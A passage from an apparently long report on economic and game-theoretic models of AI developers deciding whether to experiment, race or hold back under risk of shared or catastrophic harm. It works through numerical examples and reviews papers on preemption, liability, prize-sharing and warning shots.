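| Inconclusive breakthroughs and a faint continuous signal | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.45 |

Players punish each other by withholding future trials. After a conclusive breakthrough those trials are worthless, and without one the players are about to stop anyway, so threatening to withhold them has no effect. An inconclusive breakthrough at q = 0.27 raises the belief to 0.65, where a player would continue even alone, so the punishment is weaker, but it still leaves the player worse off.

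Full efficiency requires that a breakthrough at the cooperative cutoff leave q no higher than the lone cutoff, where a punished player would give up. If bad projects succeed half as often as good ones, five players meet this condition when r = 0.1 but not when r = 1. In the table's second row, bad projects succeed only a fifth as often, and five players cannot meet the condition however patient they are.

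The continuous signal in the last row is a fluctuating income that averages slightly higher for good projects. Over a short interval, this signal is about as likely to raise the belief as to lower it, and the typical change is proportional to the square root of the interval's length. The cost a player saves by holding back is proportional to the length itself. If players can change course every ten-thousandth of a unit of time, the square root is a hundred times the length. Encouraging news always has a good chance of arriving in the next moment, and a player that held back would lose the benefit.

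Hörner and colleagues prove that this restores full efficiency no matter how faint the signal is, but only in the limit as the time players need to react to one another approaches zero. For companies that revise their plans every few months, a very faint signal would presumably make little difference.

### Which news AI developers receive

None of these papers is about AI, so matching their models to stages of AI development is a judgement. Research on new methods looks most like the breakthrough models. Developers grow discouraged after weeks without a result, and one convincing success can show the whole industry that an approach works. If rivals can copy it easily, the models predict that developers will abandon unpromising ideas too early. The same applies to safety research, because a safety method may benefit every developer once one of them has found it. In the conclusive case, adding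 more developers does not make the industry search for longer.

Testing before release produces something closer to a continuous signal. Developers run many evaluations, and each shifts their beliefs a little in one direction or the other. If they shared the results promptly, threats to stop cooperating would be more likely to sustain joint effort at this stage than at any other. Developers that keep their results private lose that advantage.

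Once a system is in use, inside the company or by the public, it produces both good and bad news. Customers find profitable uses for it, which raises q, and things go wrong, which raises p. Most of these failures are inconclusive, and developers may see very few conclusive breakdowns before a serious accident.

A commercial breakthrough at one company brings the others in, and if the technology is dangerous, breakdowns then arrive sooner because more developers are using it. A rival's breakthrough is a reason to restart for a developer that stopped because q was too low. A developer that stopped because p was too high needs evidence about safety, which a rival's commercial success does not supply.

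## What changes when a breakdown harms every developer or ends the game?

So far, a breakdown has harmed only the developer that suffered it. This section considers two variants of Keller and Rady's model, one in which every breakdown harms every developer and one in which a breakdown ends the game. Both derivations are this report's own, adapted from Keller and Rady's equations.

### When a breakdown hurts everyone

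We return to the example with conclusive breakdowns (r = 1, s = 2, h = 8, λ = 1). The only change is that every developer now loses h when a breakdown occurs, whoever causes it. They all survive and can switch to the safe option.

Suppose the developers act as one and all use the risky option until the first breakdown. Each then bears a cost of rh + s, where it previously bore rh/N + s on average. The expected cost per developer is

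p · [Nλ/(r + Nλ)] · (rh + s)

which is less than s, the cost of holding back, when p is below

(r + Nλ)s / [Nλ(rh + s)]

As in the original model, the group does best when either everyone or no one uses the technology, because the extra loss and the information both rise in proportion to total use.

The cutoff is still 0.40 for a lone developer, but for a pair it falls to 0.30, from 0.50 when the harm is private. For ten developers it is 0.22. A larger group still discovers a danger sooner, but the breakdown no longer harms only one member.

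Now let two developers decide separately, each expecting the other to use the technology until the first breakdown. A developer's own use still costs it 8p − 2 more per unit of time than holding back. If the technology is dangerous, though, two developers that carry on in ignorance lose 6.67 each, while holding back would cost them 2. Discovering the danger therefore saves a developer 4.67. A developer keeps using the technology as long as 4.67p is at least 8p − 2, which is true up to p = 0.60. With private harm, it would do so only up to 0.33. For N developers the limit is

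(r + Nλ)s / [λ(rh + s)]

or N times the cooperative cutoff.

Shared harm makes each developer bolder because its own restraint no longer protects it. Suppose p is 0.50 and the rival is certain to continue until a breakdown occurs. If the technology is dangerous, a developer expects to lose 6.67 by joining in and 6.00 by holding back throughout, since restraint only postpones the breakdown. If the technology is sound, it loses nothing by joining in and 2 by holding back. Joining in is therefore better, with an expected loss of 3.33 rather than 4.00. If both held back, each would lose only 2.

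Racing, in which both developers use the technology at full speed, is one of several possible outcomes at such beliefs. Any common cutoff between p = 0.30 and p = 0.60 is an equilibrium. At the lowest cutoff, both developers race up to p = 0.30 and hold back above it, as a cooperating pair would. A lone developer would use the technology at p = 0.35, but a developer with a rival holds back there because a period without breakdowns would bring the rival in and add a second source of breakdowns. The developers' main problem is now to coordinate on a low cutoff, whereas with private harm it was to get anyone to experiment.

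Many accidents would probably hurt rivals less than the developer responsible. If the rival suffers a fraction φ of the loss h, the cooperative cutoff for two developers in the example is 6/(12 + 8φ), and racing sustains itself up to 2/(6 − 8φ/3). Both equal 0.40 at φ = 3/8. Developers use the technology too little for their joint good if rivals suffer less than three eighths of the loss, and may use it too much if rivals suffer more. The same industry could therefore be too cautious about minor product failures and take too much risk with accidents that damage trust in all AI companies.

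### When a breakdown ends the game

For a lone developer in Keller and Rady's example, using the technology forever, regardless of breakdowns, would cost 8p. Being able to switch after a breakdown reduces this cost by 3p, but a breakdown that ends the game removes that option.

Payoffs are easier to work with here, so let s now be what a developer earns each year by holding back, and v what it earns by using the risky option. After a breakdown, nobody earns anything. Suppose that r = 0.05, λ = 0.02, s = 1 and v = 1.2. The risky option then raises income by a fifth, but if it is dangerous, a single developer using it causes a breakdown after fifty years on average.

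Holding back forever is worth s/r, or 20. Using the technology is worth v/r = 24 if it is sound and v/(r + λ) = 17.14 if it is dangerous. A lone developer should start if 24(1 − p) + 17.14p is more than 20, which means if p is below

(r + λ)(v − s)/(λv) = 0.583

A developer learns nothing while it holds back. Once it has started, each year without a breakdown makes it more confident that starting was right, and a breakdown comes too late to act on. The developer therefore decides only once whether to start.

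Patience now makes a lone developer less willing to experiment, because a patient developer has more future income to lose. With survivable breakdowns, patience made it more willing. If r falls from 0.05 to 0.01, the developer's cutoff drops from 0.583 to 0.25. At r = 0.10, it would start unless it was certain that the technology was dangerous.

Two developers using a dangerous technology double the hazard, so each can expect a payoff of only 1.2/0.09, or 13.33. A cooperating pair should therefore start only if p is below 0.375. If the two decide separately, however, racing is an equilibrium for p up to 0.75.

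Each of the three cutoffs is the value of p at which the gain from using the technology equals the expected loss. Using it adds 0.2 to a developer's yearly income and 0.02p to the yearly chance of ending the game. If the technology is dangerous, a lone developer's future is worth 17.14, so the expected loss is 0.343p a year, which equals 0.2 at p = 0.583. A racing rival reduces the value of that future to 13.33. The developer then has less to lose, so its expected loss falls to 0.267p a year and its cutoff rises to 0.75. A cooperating pair counts the loss to both developers, 0.533p a year, so its cutoff is 0.375.

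At p = 0.50, for instance, each developer's expected payoff is 18.67 if both race and 20 if both hold back forever. A developer that holds back while its rival races has an expected payoff of only 17.14. A prize for arriving first, which this calculation leaves out, would strengthen the incentive to race.

In general, when a breakdown ends the game, the cooperative cutoff is (r + Nλ)(v − s)/(Nλv) and the racing cutoff is N times that. These are the formulas for survivable shared harm, with v − s as the payoff given up by holding back and s/r as the loss from a breakdown. A terminal breakdown is therefore equivalent to a shared loss of everything the safe option would have earned. The table applies both sets of formulas to their examples.

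| Developers | Survivable shared harm: cooperative cutoff | Racing sustains itself up to | Terminal harm: cooperative cutoff | Racing sustains itself up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.80 | 0.31 | 0.92 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.27 | Any belief |

In the last row, four developers would keep racing even if they were certain that the technology was dangerous. Each would expect 9.23 from racing and 9.09 from being the only one to stop, although each would get 20 if all four stopped. This result depends on λ being the same for every developer and on each developer adding to the danger. A developer would have much more reason to stop if stopping could prevent the catastrophe.

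These cutoffs are also based only on the developers' own income. If the catastrophe caused outsiders a loss of 60, which is 1.5 times the combined value of holding back to the pair, the efficient cutoff for two developers would fall from 0.375 to 0.167.

### How encouragement becomes discouragement

With private harm, the prospect of drawing in a rival encourages a developer to experiment. Under terminal harm, the rival's arrival leaves the developer worse off. The rival's trials can still reassure the developer, but any trial that reveals a danger also ends the game.

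Suppose that p is 0.55 and the rival will start as soon as the belief falls to 0.50. A developer that was sure to remain alone would go ahead, because its expected payoff would be 20.23, compared with 20 from holding back. But if nothing happens for ten years, the belief reaches 0.50, the rival starts, and the hazard doubles. The prospect of the rival starting lowers the expected payoff from going ahead to 19.19, so the developer holds back. The rival can make the same calculation, so neither starts, though either would if it were sure to remain alone.

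Such mutual restraint is an equilibrium at beliefs above 0.50, while racing is an equilibrium at beliefs up to 0.75. Between these values both are equilibria, and the model does not determine which will occur. Fudenberg and Koh, whose firms also face a common disaster, find conditions under which either racing or restraint can occur.

The developers will not both hold back when the belief p is below 0.50. Even if its rival holds back, a developer gains by using the technology briefly and then stopping, because the extra income of 0.2 a year exceeds the expected loss of 0.02 × p × 20, or 0.4p. Yet the pair would be better off holding back whenever p is above 0.375. Between 0.375 and 0.50, their situation resembles a prisoner's dilemma, in which each developer gains by going ahead whatever the other does and both end up worse off.

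A developer whose belief p is above 0.75 does better to wait when its rival is racing. This applies when the rival is more optimistic or has more to gain, since a rival with the same payoffs and beliefs would not race either. A developer that starts with a belief of 0.80 should wait about fourteen years. If the world is still intact, its belief will have fallen to 0.75 and it should join the race. Unlike an ordinary free-rider, the developer is exposed while it waits, and by its own estimate there is a 20 per cent chance that the rival will end the game during those years. Waiting is worth 15.54, barely more than the 15.47 from racing immediately, while a halt by both would be worth 20.

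### Adopting gradually when harm is hard to undo

Published work on AI and irreversible harm mostly considers a society deciding how fast to adopt a technology, and usually assumes that a disaster leaves part of the economy intact. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy of many sectors, each of which can switch to a new technology that improves faster than the old one. If the new technology turns out to have harmful uses, a disaster strikes at a random time, and some of the sectors that have adopted it cannot switch back. The disaster does more damage if the technology has improved more by then.

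A sector should adopt the new technology once the extra output exceeds the expected loss from being stuck with a harmful technology. As years pass without a disaster, the belief p falls and the extra output grows, so more sectors should adopt. Under weak conditions, adoption starts slowly and then accelerates as society grows more confident that no disaster is coming.

In their numerical example, p starts at 0.20, and if a disaster is going to happen, it arrives after 20 years on average. Half the adopting sectors cannot switch back, and damages range from one to five times a sector's output. Full adoption takes about 40 years when growth is 2 per cent a year under the old technology and 2.6 per cent under the new one. It takes almost 60 years when growth under the new technology is 3.8 per cent.

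With these numbers, their adoption condition implies that at the higher growth rate the first sector adopts after about 9 years instead of 18, because the technology is soon much more productive. The last sector adopts after about 59 years instead of 43, because a faster-growing technology would also do faster-growing damage. A more promising technology can therefore justify a longer wait for the most dangerous uses, but sectors where damages are small relative to output should adopt more when growth is higher.

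Private firms adopt too soon if they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with firms whose losses are the square root of society's, so firms in a sector that causes damage of five lose about 2.2. With these smaller losses and the lower growth rate, the same condition implies full adoption after about 31 years. Firms may also adopt in the wrong order if they would lose least in the sectors that could harm society most. A temporary ban on the most dangerous uses can correct the order, but a uniform tax cannot.

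Adopting slowly helps in this model because a disaster spares the sectors that have not adopted. The benefit also depends on society learning at the same speed however many sectors use the technology. If a disaster arrived on the same schedule but destroyed every sector, slow adoption would protect nothing. If wider use made a disaster more likely, slow adoption would make the world safer but would also slow learning, as in the bandit models.

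### When delay pays

*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) models a planner who chooses how widely to adopt AI in each of two periods. If AI is harmful, the chance of finding out before the second period equals the share of the economy that adopts it in the first. Gans calls this learning by doing and contrasts it with lab learning, where evidence arrives at a fixed rate even if nobody adopts AI.

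Suppose full adoption brings a benefit of 1 in each period, harmful AI does damage of 3, and the planner gives the second period a weight of 0.9. If the planner could learn nothing, it would adopt AI whenever p was below 0.33.

With learning by doing and reversible adoption, the planner should adopt AI fully up to p = 0.49. The planner can learn whether AI is harmful only by adopting it, and will abandon it if it proves harmful. At p = 0.40, the planner expects to lose 0.2 in the first period, but the 60 per cent chance that AI proves harmless and brings a benefit in the second period is worth 0.54 today.

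If adoption is irreversible, full adoption is best only up to p = 0.21. At 0.30, the planner should adopt in 59 per cent of the economy, and above about 0.375 it should not adopt at all. It is more cautious than a planner that cannot learn when p is below 0.33, and somewhat bolder just above that. (These figures come from the payoff equations in Gans's January 2024 manuscript. Some of the formulas printed in its propositions do not follow from those equations.)

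With lab learning, a planner has no reason to adopt early in order to learn. If adoption is reversible, the possibility of learning does not affect first-period adoption, but if adoption is irreversible, an optimistic planner should delay. Gans largely attributes the difference between his conclusions and Acemoglu and Lensman's to their assumption of lab learning. He expects laboratory evidence to be less reliable where AI interacts with human behaviour, because a test can show a system's direct effects but not how people will adapt to it.

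Terminal harm strengthens the case for laboratory testing, because a test can reveal the danger while the developer can still act. The lone developer in the terminal example starts with a belief of 0.70 that the system is dangerous, which is too high to go ahead. Suppose a test exposes a dangerous system half the time and never flags a sound one. A clean result lowers the belief to 0.54, and the developer can go ahead. If the test finds a problem, the developer holds back and loses nothing. Testing restores some of the option value that terminal harm takes away, provided that the test itself cannot cause the catastrophe.

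### Catastrophes that may already be under way

All these models assume that harm occurs while the technology is in use, but some catastrophes begin well before anyone notices them. *Catastrophes, delays, and learning* (Liski and Salanié, 2026) studies a planner who controls a stock, such as atmospheric carbon dioxide. If the stock exceeds an unknown threshold, it triggers a catastrophe after a random delay. The planner can observe the catastrophe but not the trigger. The paper compares this to skating on thin ice. After the first crack, the skater can still turn back, and the damage depends on how far from the shore the ice finally breaks.

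The "legacy of the past" is the probability that past actions have already triggered a catastrophe. For AI, the stock might be the capability of the systems in use. Suppose that a new generation of systems has a 10 per cent chance of having triggered a catastrophe, which would arrive after ten years on average. If developers build nothing more capable, the legacy falls to 6.3 per cent after five years without a catastrophe and 3.9 per cent after ten.

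This gives a pause a purpose it lacked in the bandit models, where developers learned nothing and never resumed if they all held back. In Liski and Salanié's model, the planner learns by waiting because a catastrophe already under way would tend to become apparent. In one of their two main cases, the planner first reduces the stock and later lets it rise again, possibly beyond its earlier peak. A temporary halt can therefore be optimal even without new tests or advances in safety.

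Their two cases differ in whether a retreat would limit the damage. If it would, the planner should be more cautious when the legacy is higher, as with a strict lockdown early in a pandemic. If it would not, the planner becomes fatalistic. When a catastrophe is probably coming anyway and nothing can soften it, the planner is better off enjoying the benefits in the meantime, so the final stock is higher when the legacy at the stopping point is higher.

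Under terminal harm, developers race for the same reason: caution is worth less when a catastrophe already looks unavoidable. There, though, the threat comes from what a rival is doing now. The fatalistic case applies if an AI catastrophe would be just as severe after a retreat, and the cautious case applies if developers could shut systems down or restrict access before the damage spread. In Liski and Salanié's model, a retreat can reduce the damage from a catastrophe that has already been triggered, but it can't prevent or delay it. That may be too pessimistic for AI systems that people can still switch off.

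They model a single planner, so there is no rivalry. They discuss related work by Guillouët and Martimort (2024), in which crossing an unknown threshold makes a catastrophe more likely and the catastrophe ends the game. The players there are successive selves of one planner, and later selves may not know what earlier ones did.

*Threatening thresholds* (Diekert, 2017) appears to be the closest to the terminal case among published games between separate parties. The players share a resource that collapses if their combined use exceeds a threshold in any period, and they start at a level known to be safe. If increasing use is worthwhile at all, they increase it once and then stay at the new level. The more valuable the safe level is, the less they experiment, which allows players acting separately to coordinate on what Diekert calls a "cautious" equilibrium.

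The value of the safe option matters in the terminal example too. If holding back earned 1.1 a year instead of 1, two developers would sustain a race only up to p = 0.375, half the previous limit. But Diekert's players learn immediately whether a step was safe and can stop there with no further danger, whereas AI developers that survive a year of racing are somewhat reassured but face the same hazard the next year.

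## How does a prize for going first turn waiting into a race?

In the terminal example, a developer earned more by using the risky option but gained nothing by using it before its rival. If moving first brings an advantage, each developer must also consider when the other will move. Fudenberg and Tirole analysed the standard preemption game in a 1985 paper on technology adoption.

### Why each side moves earlier

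Suppose two firms can deploy the same new technology. When the first firm deploys, it gains 100 and the other gains 20. Going first costs 160 today, but the cost falls at a rate of 10 per cent a year, and both firms discount the future at 5 per cent. A firm that was certain to go first would wait 15.7 years, until the cost had fallen to 33. Its payoff of 67 at that date is worth 30 today.

With a rival, no firm can count on waiting that long. Leading in year 15.7 yields 67 and following yields 20, so the rival gains by deploying slightly earlier. The first firm then wants to move earlier still, and so on. The undercutting stops in year 6.9, when the cost is 80 and leading and following both yield 20. Before then, each firm would rather follow.

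Competition to go first has eliminated the advantage of going first, and each firm's payoff now has a present value of 14. If one firm had led in year 15.7, its payoff would have been worth 30 and the follower's 9, so the two firms together have lost 11 by hurrying.

### When uncertainty makes rivals wait

The cost in this example falls on a known schedule. If the value of the technology is uncertain, waiting has a further benefit, because the firm can drop the project if it turns out badly. Suppose a project costs 100 and is worth 110 today, but next year will be worth either 175 or 45, with equal chance. Investing now yields 10. Waiting a year and investing only in the good case yields 35.7 on average, after discounting at 5 per cent. The extra 25.7 is the option value of waiting. If a rival might take the project during that year, waiting is still better unless the chance of that is above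 72 per cent.

Helen Weeds combined the two forces in a 2002 paper on competition in research and development. In her model, the winner takes the whole prize, but research may fail and the prize's value fluctuates. According to Tan's summary, if both kinds of uncertainty are great enough, the incentive to delay can outweigh the incentive to preempt, and both firms hold back. Weeds compares them to marathon runners who pace one another and put off the sprint.

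A variant of the example shows how this can happen. A patent is worth 220 today and will be worth either 350 or 90 next year. Research costs each firm 100 and takes less than a year, and two firms that start together each win half the time. If one starts today, the other follows at once, because an even chance of winning 220 is worth more than the 100 it costs. Each firm therefore expects to earn 10 if one starts today and 35.7 if both wait. A firm without a rival would expect 120 from starting today and 119 from waiting, so it would start. The two rivals wait because starting would set off a race that both prefer to postpone.

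Both firms may wait here because starting first gives so little advantage. If it raised a firm's chance of winning from 50 per cent to more than 54.5 per cent, the rival would lose money by following. The first firm would then have the patent to itself, so both would hurry to start. For AI, mutual waiting seems more plausible early in a research programme, when rivals can respond quickly, than when a deployment might settle the race.

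### A catastrophe that cancels out

Tan's model, in a preprint without peer review, concerns such a deployment. Two rivals can deploy AGI at a sunk cost I. With probability p the system is dangerous, and deploying it causes a catastrophe that costs each of them D. Otherwise it creates value V, of which the follower gets a share S and the leader gets the rest. Tan expects S to be close to zero. He lets p fall as time passes, on the assumption that safety research continues until deployment. In the notation used here, the payoffs are:

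Leader: (1 − S)(1 − p)V − pD − I

Follower: S(1 − p)V − pD

The race reaches its end where these are equal. The term pD appears in both, so it drops out and leaves

V = I / [(1 − 2S)(1 − p)]

as the value above which each rival would rather lead than follow. Suppose that V = 100, I = 16, p = 0.20 and S = 0. Then:

Leading yields 0.8 × 100 − 16 − 0.2D = 64 − 0.2D.

Following yields 0 − 0.2D.

Leading is better than following by 64, however large D is. If D is 500, the leader expects to lose 36 and the follower 100, so each would deploy at an expected loss to avoid following.

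Tan calls the values of V at which this happens the "suicide region". It begins at the preemption threshold and ends at the value where the leader would break even. He compares both endpoints with the threshold for a planner, who counts the damage to both parties.

| Deployment happens or pays when V exceeds | Formula with S = 0 | D = 500 | D = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption threshold | I/(1 − p) | 20 | 20 |
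| Leader's break-even value | (I + pD)/(1 − p) | 145 | 270 |
| Planner's threshold | (I + 2pD)/(1 − p) | 270 | 520 |

Doubling the cost of the catastrophe doubles the width of the region, from 125 to 250. A costlier catastrophe raises the value that would justify deployment but leaves the rivals' behaviour unchanged. In general, the region exists when D is greater than S·I/[(1 − 2S)p], so with S = 0 any positive cost is enough. (The condition printed in Tan's second proposition does not follow from his thresholds, and his third proposition has the sign of the region's width reversed.)

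He contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, in which a party that refrains from attacking stays safe. The follower's payoff there is about zero, so it doesn't cancel out the attacker's expected loss, and a more destructive war is a stronger deterrent.

### How far back the race unravels

Although V fluctuates over time in Tan's model, his thresholds come from comparing payoffs at the moment of deployment. He does not include the value of the option to wait, which he leaves to future research. The model therefore does not rule out Weeds's mutual delay for AGI. Whether it can occur depends on what the rivals expect to happen later.

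Suppose V stays at 100 and D at 500 while p falls over time. If both rivals plan to deploy when p reaches 0.10, the leader gains 24 and the follower loses 50, so each wants to deploy slightly sooner, when p is higher. At p = 0.14 the leader only breaks even, but the follower loses 70, so each still wants to go earlier. At p = 0.20 the leader loses 36 and the follower loses 100. The rivals keep moving their plans earlier until p = 0.84, where both lose 420. If safety research reduces p by about a fifth each year from a starting value of 1, a lone developer would wait at least ten years, while the two rivals would deploy within the first year.

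Each step of this argument assumes that the rival is about to deploy. The argument starts from a date when deployment would be profitable for the leader and works backwards. If p stayed at 0.20, there would be no such date. Each rival would get 0 if neither ever deployed and −36 if it deployed alone, so neither deploying would be an equilibrium. Racing would also be an equilibrium, but only because each rival feared that the other was about to deploy.

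The rivals in the example are also equally capable. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) analyse states at different levels of technology in *Safety Not Guaranteed*. In their model, a laggard that is not very capable, or is only moderately hostile to the leader, does not use the risky technology unless it catches up.

### If holding back lowers the risk

The cancellation also requires the probability of catastrophe to be the same whoever deploys. Suppose that if one developer holds back, its rival is less hurried and tests for longer, which lowers the probability p from 0.20 to 0.10. If D is 500, the developer gets −36 from leading and −50 from following, so it still deploys. If D is 1,000, it gets −136 from leading and −100 from following, so it holds back.

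The general condition for holding back, again with S = 0, is

D × (reduction in p) > (1 − p)V − I

where p on the right is the risk if the developer itself deploys now. The right side is 64 in the example. A reduction of ten percentage points is enough if D is above 640, and a reduction of one point is enough if D is above 6,400, or 64 times the prize. Tan's result that the size of the catastrophe is irrelevant therefore depends on the two risks being exactly equal. If restraint lowers the risk at all, a large enough catastrophe deters.

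The same arithmetic can make a race worse. If a developer thinks its rival would deploy at p = 0.25, leading is better by 89 when D is 500 and by 314 when D is 5,000. Among developers who believe their rivals are less careful, those who fear a catastrophe most will therefore hurry most. Tan calls this the saviour's trap, and he finds the belief behind it in public statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, who cannot all be right.

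It is unclear which case better describes AI. In the terminal example, holding back always reduced the danger. A developer also competes for customers and talent well before final deployment, and its restraint in those years may give everyone more time for safety research. Tan's assumption fits best at the very end, when the rival has a finished system and will release it whatever the developer does.

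Qi's preliminary preprint, *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, models firms whose deployment risk falls as they spend more time on development. In the model, firms still release earlier than is best for society because of the first-mover advantage.

### When a higher cost makes restraint possible

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) reach a more hopeful conclusion about large catastrophes. In their model, two countries choose at the same time between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. Exactly one country will develop AGI, and it gets A while the other gets B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of developing AGI. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to x. Both lose c if either accelerates.

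Suppose that A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.25. A country's expected payoffs are then:

| Its own choice | Cost c | Rival at baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 10 | 60 | 30 |
| Accelerate | 10 | 70 | 50 |
| Baseline | 30 | 60 | 10 |
| Accelerate | 30 | 50 | 30 |

When c is 10, each country does better by accelerating whatever its rival does, and both end up with 50 instead of 60. This is a prisoner's dilemma. When c is 30, each country does best to match its rival, so mutual restraint and mutual acceleration are both equilibria. This is a coordination game. The game changes from the first kind to the second at c = (0.5 − x)(A − B), which is 20 here.

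The two models are closer than their conclusions suggest. If the rival accelerates, the country will bear c whatever it does, so c cancels out, as Tan argues, and accelerating is better by 20 at either value of c. The size of c affects the choice only if the rival is holding back, because the country would then create the danger by accelerating. Tan says that the RAND model describes the choice before a race begins, whereas his own takes the rival's acceleration as given. The models therefore differ on whether each side takes the other's racing for granted. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can speed up or pause at any time, and racing remains an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can develop.

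Abraham and colleagues assume that the danger is the same whether one country accelerates or both do, and they list this among the model's limitations. If c were 30 with one country accelerating and 60 with both, a country whose rival accelerated would get 0 by accelerating too and 10 by holding back. Holding back would then be the better choice whatever the rival did. Mutual acceleration remains an equilibrium only if the second country to accelerate adds less than 20 to c.

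They also study a version with repeated rounds, in which AGI may arrive in any round and the countries earn some income until it does. Suppose the countries agree to keep to the baseline, and both will accelerate permanently if either breaks the agreement. Each earns 3 a round if both keep to it, 2 if both accelerate, and 5 if it accelerates alone. With c at 10 and a one in ten chance of AGI in each round, keeping the agreement is worth 87 and breaking it 73. If the chance is one in two, keeping it is worth 63.0 and breaking it 63.5. The threat of future punishment deters less when AGI is likely to arrive sooner. The example also assumes that the countries earn more in the meantime by going slowly than by accelerating together, which may not be true in a fast-growing market.

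The RAND report had two named reviewers, under RAND's own procedures rather than a journal's.

### Racing at a loss, and promises to go slower

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), working independently of Tan's framework, also find in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* that firms may race for AGI even when they expect it to harm them. In their model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Above a critical market size, the expected value of achieving AGI is negative, but the firms still race. In an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three work, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

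They are more optimistic than Tan about what one firm can do. If a firm can credibly commit to investing more in safety and moving more slowly, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them can be better off. In this case, holding back lowers the risk. The commitment has to be credible because a firm that merely announced a slower pace would be tempted to abandon it once its rivals had slowed. This is a working paper and has not been peer reviewed.

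Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, gives a less encouraging estimate of what one firm's restraint achieves. In Gan's model, three labs each choose how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable, and each lab's research adds to a common hazard. Racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that served their joint interest, they would take 69 months, and the chance would fall to 4 per cent. If only one lab adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down, but not to that pace.

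Gan's paper, also unreviewed, separates the effect of the prize from the effect of sharing the hazard. Racing carries a higher chance of catastrophe than the common rule, and removing the contest for the prize would eliminate more than 90 per cent of the difference. That share depends on which effect Gan removes first. Averaged over both orders, the prize accounts for 65 per cent of the difference if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75 per cent, and 44 per cent if it is 25 per cent.

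These figures are illustrative. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then sets the contest's reward for speed so that the labs race at that pace. The result is an estimate of how much the prize would have to matter for labs to race that fast despite such a danger. Labs that believed the danger was much smaller would need less of a prize to race just as fast.

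Models also disagree about how the number of rivals affects the race. In Gan's model, each lab races harder when there are more labs, and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that dividing the same resources among more firms increases both speed and risk. Polborn (2025) argued in an earlier working paper, *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, that two rivals can be the worst case. In that model, the risk of catastrophe depends only on the most reckless player. Adding a player therefore doesn't directly raise the risk, but it makes each player less likely to win by taking a little more risk. By Polborn's equilibrium condition, adding a third player reduces the pressure towards recklessness only if the prize is worth less than the loss from a catastrophe. If the prize is worth ten times the loss, the pressure is greatest with four players.

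Polborn also finds that maximum recklessness is always an equilibrium. Once one player has taken the greatest possible risk, another player's restraint doesn't reduce the danger and only lowers its own chance of winning. More cautious equilibria can also exist, because a player that took more risk than the others would increase the danger to itself. These equilibria disappear if a small technological lead is decisive enough, even if every player values survival far more than victory.

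### Making the risk private or the prize smaller

Tan doubts that voluntary agreements can stop the race and proposes changing the payoffs instead. One remedy is a liability K that only the deployer bears. With S = 0, the preemption threshold becomes (I + pK)/(1 − p). In the example with D at 500, a liability of 500 raises the threshold from 20 to 145, and a liability of 1,000 raises it to 270, the planner's threshold. Tan concludes that the liability should be 2D, because the planner counts the damage to both rivals.

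No court could collect after an existential catastrophe, so Tan would have the deployer post collateral in advance, for instance in an escrow account, and forfeit it for deploying without an independent safety certificate. The formula assumes that the deployer pays only if the system proves dangerous, which has a probability of 0.20 in the example, so forfeiting 200 with certainty has the same effect as a liability of 1,000. The smaller sum matters because, as Tan acknowledges, nobody could post twice the cost of a global catastrophe. A smaller liability still raises the threshold, though a rival that expects to lose everything by coming second may be willing to pay it.

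The other remedy is to share the prize, for example through a windfall clause, an advance commitment to distribute extreme profits from AI. Tan finds that the preemption threshold reaches the planner's threshold when the follower's share is

S = pD/(I + 2pD)

which is 0.46 in the example. Leading and following are then both worth 0 at the planner's threshold, so neither rival deploys at a loss. Under the liability of 1,000, both would still expect to lose 100 there. The required share rises with D, to 0.48 if D is 1,000, and approaches one half. At exactly one half, no rival would ever pay the cost of going first. Tan regards an overshoot as a useful safety margin, but it would also bring back the free-riding that Choi and colleagues weigh against the first-mover advantage. In Gan's model, sharing can take the form of publication. If every lab released its findings at once, none could get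 ahead, and all would slow to the pace of the common rule.

Tan gives verification a more limited role. A leader that can confirm that its rival is years behind has no reason to hurry. But if the laggard learns through monitoring that the leader is about to finish, it may rush out an unsafe system. Tan would therefore combine verification with prize-sharing. Private evidence about the danger creates a further problem, because each rival may read the other's delay as a warning.

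### Whether a lesser disaster would deter

Tan predicts that a limited AI disaster, often called a warning shot, will not stop rivals from racing unless it leads governments to impose liability or prize-sharing. Many people expect the disaster alone to be enough. It may convince both sides that D is larger than they thought, but D cancels out when each side compares going first with waiting, so a larger D does not change their choice.

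A survivable breakdown would presumably also raise p, which does not cancel. In the example, raising p from 0.20 to 0.50 increases the preemption threshold only from 20 to 32, well below the prize of 100, so the rivals would still race. They would stop only if they thought the system had more than an 84 per cent chance of being dangerous.

In the RAND model, by contrast, an accident that convinced both countries that c was 30 rather than 10 would turn their prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game. Mutual restraint would then be stable if each country were confident that the other would hold back. An accident could also change what developers believe about each other. A developer would be more convinced that it must get there first if the accident happened at a rival, but an accident at its own laboratory would make it harder to keep believing that its systems were safer.

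## When would an AI developer let a rival deploy first?

An AI developer may want both to learn from a rival's results and to reach the market first. Choi and colleagues combine these incentives in a model where two firms can also test their systems privately before release.

### One firm with a test

The model has two periods. A safe system earns the firm 1 in each period it is on the market. An unsafe one causes a catastrophe as soon as the firm deploys it, which costs the firm a liability L, and the firm then withdraws it. The second period has a weight of δ relative to the first. If the firm deploys at once, its expected payoff is

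(1 − p)(1 + δ) − pL

The firm can instead spend the first period testing, with β again the probability that the test exposes an unsafe system, and deploy in the second period only after a clean result. Its expected payoff is then

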